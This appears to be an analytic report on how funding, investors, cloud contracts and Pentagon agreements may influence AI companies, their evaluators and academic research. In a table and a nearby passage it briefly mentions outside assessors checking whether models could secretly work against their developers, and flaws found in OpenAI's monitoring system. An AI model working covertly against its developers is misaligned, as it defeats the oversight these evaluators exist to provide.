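Houssard compared how academic and company researchers handled papers and code in a sample of about 9,000 AI papers. Purely academic teams still worked quite differently from companies. Mixed teams leaned towards company practice, and they did better with both their papers and their code. This may not be the result of company influence, because academics who already worked in the company style would be the most likely to find company partners.

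In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) recount a comparison that began much of this debate. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Abdalla and Abdalla compared large technology companies to the tobacco industry. They asked readers to imagine the largest health policy conference of 2019 with tobacco companies paying for the event and for many of its speakers, an allusion to that year's NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They also found that the large majority of the computer science faculty they examined had at some point worked for a large technology company or taken money or an award from one.

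"At some point" covers a student prize from fifteen years ago as well as a current salary, and a financial tie does not show that anyone's findings changed. The comparison shows that technology companies have the means to do what tobacco companies did. Historians needed the tobacco companies' own documents to show that those companies had used such means.

Missing disclosures are easier to prove. Casper and colleagues found that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy had omitted the company affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. One of the five was Meta's vice-president for AI research. A note later added to the article acknowledges that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it names neither the authors nor the affiliations. The argument for more evidence may be sound, but readers were entitled to know that some of the people making it had a stake in slower regulation.

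### What companies report and what they keep

Much of the evidence about harm from an AI product is in the manufacturer's logs, whereas a university can study a drug without the manufacturer's help. Bak-Coleman and colleagues build their case on this difference, and argue that industry has already distorted research on technology. They rely on examples, mostly from social media, and do not measure how common the problem is.

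Two of their examples concern published results. In one study of well-being, Meta's researchers accepted a benefit as real at a threshold of p < 0.1, where p is the probability of seeing a result at least that large by chance if there were no effect. In a joint project with academics on the 2020 American election, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after a correction for the number of tests. The team treated the result as not significant, although it would have met the threshold used in the well-being study. Correcting for many tests is good practice, so this need not be manipulation, but it shows how much an ordinary technical choice can affect which results count.

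Bak-Coleman and colleagues also report that Meta ran 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the election project, and that the reviewers did not know about them. They compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while somebody measures its pollution. The academics on the team could have been honest and still published a misleading picture.

Unpublished work normally comes to light only through leaks. In 2025 four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents that, they said, showed the company hiding research on risks to children in virtual reality. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect the privacy of minors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues treat such leaks as a small part of a much larger problem. They may be right, but a handful of leaks cannot show how common the problem is. In medicine, researchers record trials in registries before they start, so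 others can see when results are missing. Journals that publish technology research do not usually require this.

Companies may also publish less for reasons unrelated to any particular finding. Strauss and colleagues saw signs of a general fall in public AI papers between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind, and mention reports that DeepMind was holding work back from competitors. A company that publishes less to protect its lead will also withhold some unwelcome results, even if nobody singles them out.

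### The case for working with companies

Companies have a good answer to many of these complaints, because researchers often need their data and systems. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes how data, computing power and talent have moved to private laboratories. Two of the three winners of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry worked at Google DeepMind. A researcher who refuses all dealings with companies will often study weaker or older systems than the ones people use. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get, and they do not want to separate academia from industry completely.

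Chesterman and Loy propose that universities stop competing at the frontier and concentrate on judging and checking research, but checking also requires access. The companies' reply is a strong argument for cooperation, but it does not settle who should choose the checkers or decide what they may publish. Those questions matter most for evaluators, whose work is to produce findings about the company that pays them or gives them access.

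### FrontierMath and its undisclosed sponsor

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of new, unpublished mathematics problems. Existing models scored under 2% on it, as Fortune (2025) reported. On 20 December OpenAI unveiled a model called o3 that scored just over 25%. Epoch disclosed at about the same time that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

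In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained about OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath maths benchmark in a post on the online forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the post said that more than 60 contributing mathematicians had not known of OpenAI's involvement. Most had believed that only Epoch would use their problems. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure.

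Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and could see the solutions to all but a set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, which it requested before the November launch but received only shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract did not stop Epoch from telling its contributors that an AI company was paying, so Epoch was partly at fault.

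None of these accounts contains evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but The Decoder quotes him as saying that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it has tested the model on the held-back problems. The sponsorship damaged Epoch's ability to certify the result, which was most of the value of an independent benchmark.

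The secrecy looks bad on all three questions from the first section. Epoch exists to inform the public, a sponsor's contract kept Epoch quiet, and the mathematicians had no say. However, the secrecy lasted less than three months, and a compromise has to last, so this was a serious lapse but probably not a compromise.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly from the start. It seems to have kept this promise. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists paid work for OpenAI, including an audit of FrontierMath data in 2026, and engagements with Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It also lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Epoch therefore has money that does not depend on the companies it tests, though it now has one very large donor.

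### Evaluators inside the companies

Epoch could look for other sponsors, but an evaluator who wants to examine a company's unreleased models can get access only from that company. Financial reserves cannot remove this resource dependence, because the evaluator has no other supplier to find, however long the reserves last.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, because the information a company most wants to protect can also be the best evidence of a risk. In the summer of 2026, two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, tried such an arrangement at OpenAI, giving the company a 61-page report and agreeing to publish only a broad summary. Reuters' *External evaluators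 find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October were much better. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can dispute these in public as long as it does not reveal what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

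In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) details the restrictions. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

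| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Limits on access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to, and can withhold material on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower in scope than METR's own published proposal |
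| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's tests of alignment after training | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI does not define; its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought only two of the four assessors could talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. The criticism of the access is fair given what Altman had promised, though the terms for publication have improved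 since the summer pilot.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects what readers can judge. OpenAI can also request delays to publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse lightly.

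Rights like these are useful only if evaluators exercise them, as METR regularly does. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions unless the report noted otherwise. When it reviewed a chapter of an Anthropic risk report, it listed the private material it had seen, including five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026)).

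The October terms faced a hard test in November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR published its estimate anyway, and also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator under heavy influence would probably not have published those findings. But outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind them, so they have to trust METR.

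The selection of evaluators is harder to deal with, because both companies choose their own. A company that never interfered with a draft could still invite back the evaluators who gave it the least trouble. Anthropic has likened METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station permanently inside large banks, but regulators appoint those examiners, and a bank cannot replace the ones it dislikes.

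## How investors and cloud providers influence AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI can choose their evaluators because the evaluators cannot get access to their models from anyone else. The two companies are in a weaker position with the investors who finance them and the cloud providers who rent them computers. Frontier companies, the few that build the most capable models, must order computing power years before they know how much of it customers will pay for.

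AI companies have usually spent more on training and serving models than they earn, though Anthropic is now close to breaking even on operations. It took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Its net loss for the first nine months of the year was about $104 billion, but Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* explains that most of this came from accounting adjustments, chiefly on convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares), whose recorded cost rises with the company's value. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still held about $132 billion, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

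Anthropic depends on outsiders mainly because of its spending commitments. It disclosed about $895 billion of them, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due in the year to September 2027. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue for that year would be about $68 billion, so computing alone would use it up. From then until the end of 2030, the commitments average about $116 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow by about 70% to cover them, which is plausible for a company that grew by 47% in a single quarter. If growth stalled, Anthropic would have to draw on its reserves and then raise more money from its investors.

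Committing to less computing in advance would also have been expensive. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss largely on $5 billion of short-term computing, which cost much more than multi-year contracts. A frontier company can pay more for computing to stay flexible, or pay less under a long contract that it can afford only if it grows.

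OpenAI publishes no comparable accounts. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* cites a Reuters source who said in October 2026 that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI was raising money at the time, reportedly at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so it had an incentive to present its growth favourably.

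### What each kind of contract allows

The fullest official account of these deals is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published in January 2025. The FTC had used its legal powers to demand information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff described the effects on competition as possibilities to watch and accused nobody of breaking the law.

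Equity gives its holder a share of the company's value and normally a vote, and enough votes win board seats. The cloud providers have mostly invested in AI companies without getting votes or board seats. Google and Amazon hold Anthropic shares that carry no votes on ordinary matters. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board from November 2023 until it gave up the place in July 2024.

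Consultation rights require a company to inform an investor, or ask its opinion, before making certain decisions. The investor cannot block these decisions, but it has time to object and adjust its own plans. FTC staff were concerned about these rights because the cloud providers also sell AI models and could use a partner's confidential plans to compete with it.

Exclusivity stops an AI company from buying computing power or selling its models through anyone else. Microsoft was once OpenAI's only cloud provider. In January 2025 it accepted a right of first refusal instead, which let it match a rival's offer of new capacity, and in October 2025 it gave that up too. In return, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

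The FTC staff also found that the AI companies had committed to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. Suppose a provider invests $4 billion and the AI company must spend $3 billion of it on that provider's machines. The provider gets shares, and most of its cash comes back as sales. The AI company gets computing power that it needs anyway, but its engineers adapt their software to one provider's chips, so switching becomes slow and expensive. Such commitments have become very large. According to Wall Street Journal reporting on Anthropic's prospectus, quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic owes $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, all of them shareholders, "regardless of actual usage".

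A revenue share entitles its holder to part of a company's sales revenue. The company pays it even when making a loss, and the holder gains from anything that raises sales, whatever the effect on profits or safety. Under their October 2025 agreement, OpenAI was to keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most economically valuable work. The panel's scientific judgement would therefore affect how much money each company received.

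Convertible notes are loans that can later become shares. They give investors influence when the conversion depends on something the company must do. OpenAI's investors provided $6.6 billion in October 2024 on terms that let them reopen the deal if the company did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, but could cut it by $10 billion if the restructuring was not finished by the end of the year. Investors can also pay in stages. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a page on an investment site, puts Amazon's total commitment to Anthropic at up to $33 billion, part of it tied to milestones. Of all these instruments, conditional funding comes closest to an instruction, because it ties a sum of money to a particular decision and a deadline.

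A supplier can gain influence over an AI company without owning shares in it. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI arm, which builds the rival model Grok, up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms running into 2029. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts the rate at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, or $37 billion a year, which is more than half of what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate.

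Anthropic has at least spread its spending across several suppliers. Its contracts with SpaceX, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, together with contracts worth up to $86 billion with two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda, give a score of a little over 0.2 on the concentration measure used above for the Turing Institute. Five equal suppliers would give a similar score. But the score understates Anthropic's risk over the next three years, because the SpaceX payments fall due much faster than the rest.

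### OpenAI's nonprofit and its investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investment and pay investors a limited return. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had no duty to increase anyone's profits, so it was formally free to ignore investors.

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had lost their confidence. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Many of them held equity in the company, which was worth more than $80 billion. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and two of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and the staff.

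The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not withstand the reaction. This was partly its own fault, because the directors gave no detailed reasons and employees had little cause to side with them. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that trust had broken down between Altman and the board, and that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. So nobody knows whether a board with clear, documented safety reasons would also have lost. The employees probably mattered more than Microsoft did, although their threat to leave was so credible only because Microsoft had offered them jobs.

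In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to move its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns, and to end the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, could challenge this because they oversee charities. In May 2025, after talks with them, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had become a competitor, had sued to stop the restructuring, but a federal judge refused an injunction in March 2025, so OpenAI was able to restructure before any trial.

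OpenAI completed it in October 2025. The limits on investors' returns disappeared. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, but the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors. The attorneys general imposed conditions:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and leave shareholders' returns aside.
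- A safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model.
- OpenAI must warn the attorneys general in advance of major changes to its governance.

Investors therefore got the ordinary shares they had asked for but failed to get rid of the nonprofit. SoftBank's deadline did not force the nonprofit out, because the two attorneys general had more leverage. Their conditions depend on their successors' willingness to enforce them, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Fortune (2026) quotes one observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure kept the company from getting a good price on the stock market.

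### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose declared purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware law lets its directors pursue that purpose at shareholders' expense, but only shareholders can sue if the directors don't. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that some experts thought the company had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expected the real test to come when the public benefit became costly.

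When Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it explained that its legal form let directors weigh the public interest but left them accountable only to shareholders. The trust was meant to make directors accountable to more than shareholders. Its five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and would in time elect most of the company's directors.

A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders could rewrite the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes this power as a failsafe against the trustees and explains that the required majority would rise over time. Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement. Just before the prospectus appeared, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street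 Journal article, still called the trust opaque.

The trust was also slow to use its powers. One of its four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). For at least four months, the trust therefore lacked its intended board majority. The board had three trust directors and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

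Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus changed these arrangements for the stock market. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes the five share classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | Ordinary matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mostly strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | Only what the law requires | Yes |
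| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A narrow set of issues | No |

Anthropic's trust picks three of the company's seven directors by itself, though press accounts usually say it picks four. It nominates a fourth, but a committee that the founders are expected to control must consent before anyone can appoint or remove that person, according to *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, HeadTopics' digest of Associated Press reporting. The founders' votes decide the other three seats. If the founders and the trust disagreed about safety, the deciding director would be someone both had accepted.

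*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trustees have no say in daily management or strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that they cannot dismiss Amodei directly. They would have to act through the directors they choose.

Dissolving Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust now takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their control. The 2023 failsafe protected investors from the trustees, whereas the new one protects the founders, and investors cannot use it without every founder's agreement. The founders' control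 ends only after fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days and a further 450-day transition has passed.

Anthropic tells investors that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to the filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The company might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose. The interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, and outsiders will find it hard to take over the company.

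This structure protects Anthropic from investors about as well as company law allows. Google and Amazon have no ordinary votes, and no number of new public shares can outvote the founders. But it depends on seven founders, each with a stake worth more than $20 billion. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal financial motive but doesn't remove the pressure, because a founder who wants to give generously also wants a high share price. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like one concerned with AI safety. If he is right, the structure would stop an outside party from taking control of Anthropic, but would do much less if commercial pressure changed the founders' judgement.

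### Money from the Gulf

In July 2025 *Wired* published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, probably including the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He had argued in public that democracies should lead in AI. He conceded that the money would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He thought that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier.

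Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was willing to take purely financial investment from the Gulf, but he still opposed putting very large training centres there because their hosts could seize or exploit them. In September 2025 the Qatar Investment Authority, the country's sovereign wealth fund, joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* reports.

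Critics answer that a company cannot treat an investor as passive if it expects to ask that investor for more money. Their best argument comes from Amodei's memo, in which he admitted that the hope of money in later rounds could give Gulf investors some soft power and make their requests harder to resist. He proposed to hold firm if they asked. People whose budgets depend on a funder usually intend to hold firm, so publishing the limits would have been a stronger safeguard, because outsiders could then have seen if Anthropic crossed them. Anthropic announced Qatar's investment, but the public learned its reasoning from a leak.

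Critics can also object that accepting the money rewards an authoritarian government and makes the company complicit, even if the investment is passive. A year earlier, Anthropic had found this objection persuasive enough that it reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers for a block of its shares that the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX was selling. An Emirati fund bought part of that block.

Nothing public shows that Qatar's fund has asked Anthropic for any change, or received one. The fund's bargaining power has also fallen. Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares at $83 in its November flotation, raising about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Amodei had argued that Anthropic could not easily replace Gulf money. That is much less true now, so the company will need a better reason if it takes more.

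### Decisions for and against the investors

OpenAI and Anthropic have both gone against their investors on valuable contracts, which suggests that investors do not steer them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, wanted to keep the company on its cloud, but OpenAI bought capacity from Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, the last under a $38 billion contract in November 2025. In spring 2025, Britain's competition regulator had judged that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. Anthropic also went against Amazon, one of its investors, when it signed a contract of similar size with Google.

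Anthropic has also lobbied against sales by one of its investors. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI models, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still kept calling for tight limits on the sale of Nvidia's advanced chips to China, a market Nvidia badly wanted.

The decisions in investors' favour concern the companies' own organisation and finances. OpenAI reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive its investors wanted, and later restructured to remove the limits on their returns. Anthropic reversed its position on Gulf money when it needed capital. There were also good reasons for each decision besides the investors' wishes. A company would struggle to raise tens of billions of dollars with capped returns when its rivals offer ordinary shares, and OpenAI's managers might have wanted Altman back even if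 the company had no investors. The clearest case of investor influence is the restructuring, because SoftBank's contract made $10 billion conditional on it.

Most of these disagreements set one investor against another. Google gains when Anthropic does not rely on Amazon, and Amazon gains when OpenAI leaves Microsoft. A company can safely disappoint one investor because another will step in, much as an institute with several independent funders can refuse one. On some questions, though, the investors all want the same thing. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) lists the seven companies that bought a further $26 billion of Anthropic's shares privately: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. They all make or rent out AI hardware, and each earns more when AI companies train bigger models sooner.

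Evidence that Anthropic can resist a single investor is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle a decision that cost all of its investors money. The closest thing to a test is Amodei's 2026 call for a slowdown in AI development, which would hurt all of those shareholders. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and wants rules that bind the whole industry. Asking for such rules costs much less than stopping alone. A harder test would be holding back a finished model for months on safety grounds while competitors sold theirs, with $69.8 billion of computing bills due that year.

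## How government contracts shape AI companies

Governments are small customers for the largest AI companies. In June 2025 the US Defense Department announced an agreement with OpenAI valued at $200 million. At the rate of sales it reportedly gave investors in October 2026, OpenAI takes in that much in a day and a half. If a contract of this size changes what the company does, the money itself is unlikely to be the reason. The contract's terms, the working relationship that follows and the company's hope of larger orders matter more.

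### A contract outside the ordinary rules

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies standard contract terms. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI under a separate power, using an "other transaction agreement". Such an agreement binds both sides like any contract, but the regulation does not cover it, so officials and the supplier write the terms themselves. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, says they start with a "blank sheet of paper".

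Congress first granted this power temporarily, in 1989, to the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It later made the power permanent, extended it to the whole Defense Department, and expanded it to cover prototypes and production as well as research. The department uses it to attract companies that dislike the government's accounting rules, slow awards and claims on intellectual property.

AI companies qualify easily for prototype awards. The law counts a novel military application of a commercial product as a prototype. The project must also meet one of four conditions, such as including a "nontraditional" contractor, which roughly means a company that has not worked under the full federal cost accounting standards in at least the past year. The public record of the award, HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, lists OpenAI as both a large business and a nontraditional participant.

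These agreements are exempt from the usual rules on inviting bids, publishing notices, competition and pricing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Ethics and security rules still apply, and officials must hold a competition where practicable. The GAO generally has no power to hear protests from losing bidders, which leaves them few places to complain. If a company wins a prototype award through competition and completes the work, the department can order production from it without another competition, so a small prototype award can determine who gets a large production order.

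The US Department of Defense's spending through other transaction agreements grew from $1.8 billion in the 2016 fiscal year to more than $18 billion in 2024. The GAO found that the department does not know how many prototypes have led to ordinary production contracts. President Trump nonetheless ordered defence officials in April 2025 to give the agreements preference. The law still requires the agreements to involve research or a prototype. *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026), from MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the government, sets out the option of asking Congress to widen the authority.

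Government AI contracts have no standard terms, so what they contain depends on which side has more bargaining power. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon explicitly banned mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons with no human in the decision to kill. The lack of standard terms also let the Pentagon ask for looser restrictions in 2026.

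### The ceiling and the commitment

The Department of War's official notice, *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), lists OpenAI's award at $200,000,000, which is the most the agreement can pay out. At signing, the department obligated (legally committed) $1,999,998, about 1% of that ceiling.

Breaking Defense (2025), a trade publication, contrasted OpenAI's Pentagon award with other Pentagon technology contracts, which spread large headline figures over as much as a decade. Officials expected OpenAI to finish by July 2026 but later moved the end date to June 2027. By the end of March 2026, according to the HigherGov database, they had raised the value of the award by one dollar and had still committed only about $2 million. The database may be out of date, and the department may pay for classified work in ways that do not appear there.

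In October 2025, US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, signed a larger but less well-known agreement, committing $3.5 million to OpenAI for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, the journalist Jack Poulson attributes the lack of attention partly to its being an other transaction agreement, a type of contract that does not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending website.

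OpenAI could refuse the Pentagon and lose little income, whereas the Turing Institute could not easily refuse its main funder. That income is too small to explain why OpenAI was willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives two other reasons, that the American military needs strong AI models and that the company wanted to calm a dispute between the department and the AI companies. Both may be sincere. A contract with a $200 million ceiling also gives a company a reason to hire staff with security clearances and adapt its models, while the Pentagon risks very little.

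### What the four companies agreed to do

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI had received its award in June. CDAO (2025) said the awards would help the military adopt AI and improve the companies' ability to understand and meet national security needs.

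The news site The Intercept sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Its account from September 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, shows that the companies agreed to far more than a sale of software. Each had to build prototypes for uses ranging from combat to logistics, and all four accepted these duties:

- They give the Pentagon their best language models, briefings on how those models perform and on what they expect from future ones, and advice on its AI strategy.
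- They may receive test data for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and the department's plans for adopting AI.
- Their engineers and policy staff join "tabletop exercises", in which the participants play through a simulated situation.
- They forecast the risks of their own coming models, so that the Pentagon can avoid "strategic surprise".

Google also agreed to lead seminars on responsible AI and to brief officials on how America's adversaries use the technology.

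The last duty on the list gives the companies influence over the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that it was a conflict of interest for companies to report on the risks of their own products. She thought their forecasts so far had little evidence behind them and favoured risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. The Pentagon has good reason to ask the companies, because they know things about their next models that outsiders cannot. It would still be wise to pay for a second opinion from someone with no product to sell.

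The Pentagon also stated openly in the contracts that it hoped to influence the companies. Its briefings on missions and threats were meant to "inform development / release of technologies", and the collaboration was meant to allow "iterative refinement" of frontier models in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, described the engineers as working "in lockstep" with the department.

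That is a fair description of the duties, but the documents record only what the companies promised. They do not show that any company dropped a line of research, took one up at the Pentagon's request, or trained its public models differently. A company could brief officials every month and otherwise carry on as before. Research plans and staff numbers from before and after July 2025 would be better evidence, as would tests of whether successive public models became more likely to help with military tasks.

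The companies adapted some models for the government. Anthropic built Claude Gov for classified networks. Mowshowitz says it handled classified material better than the ordinary version but still refused some requests and had separate monitoring. Adapting a product for a customer is ordinary business, but it would be concerning if the customer's preferences passed into the models that everyone else uses.

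### How amendments widen a first deal

New versions of the 2025 agreements required the companies to deliver more items. The government blacked out the descriptions of these items, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. On 6 February 2026 OpenAI and the Pentagon signed a document approving an expanded version of their agreement, numbered P00003. On 27 February they signed another amendment, which put OpenAI's models on classified networks and provided for the company's engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations.

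A prototype project is meant to expand if it works, since nobody can specify every useful application in advance. OpenAI also seems to have decided on classified work separately, and says it held back earlier because its safeguards were not ready. But an amendment is harder to refuse than a first contract. By then the company has staff with security clearances, adapted systems and military colleagues who rely on it, and the Pentagon has three other companies at the same stage.

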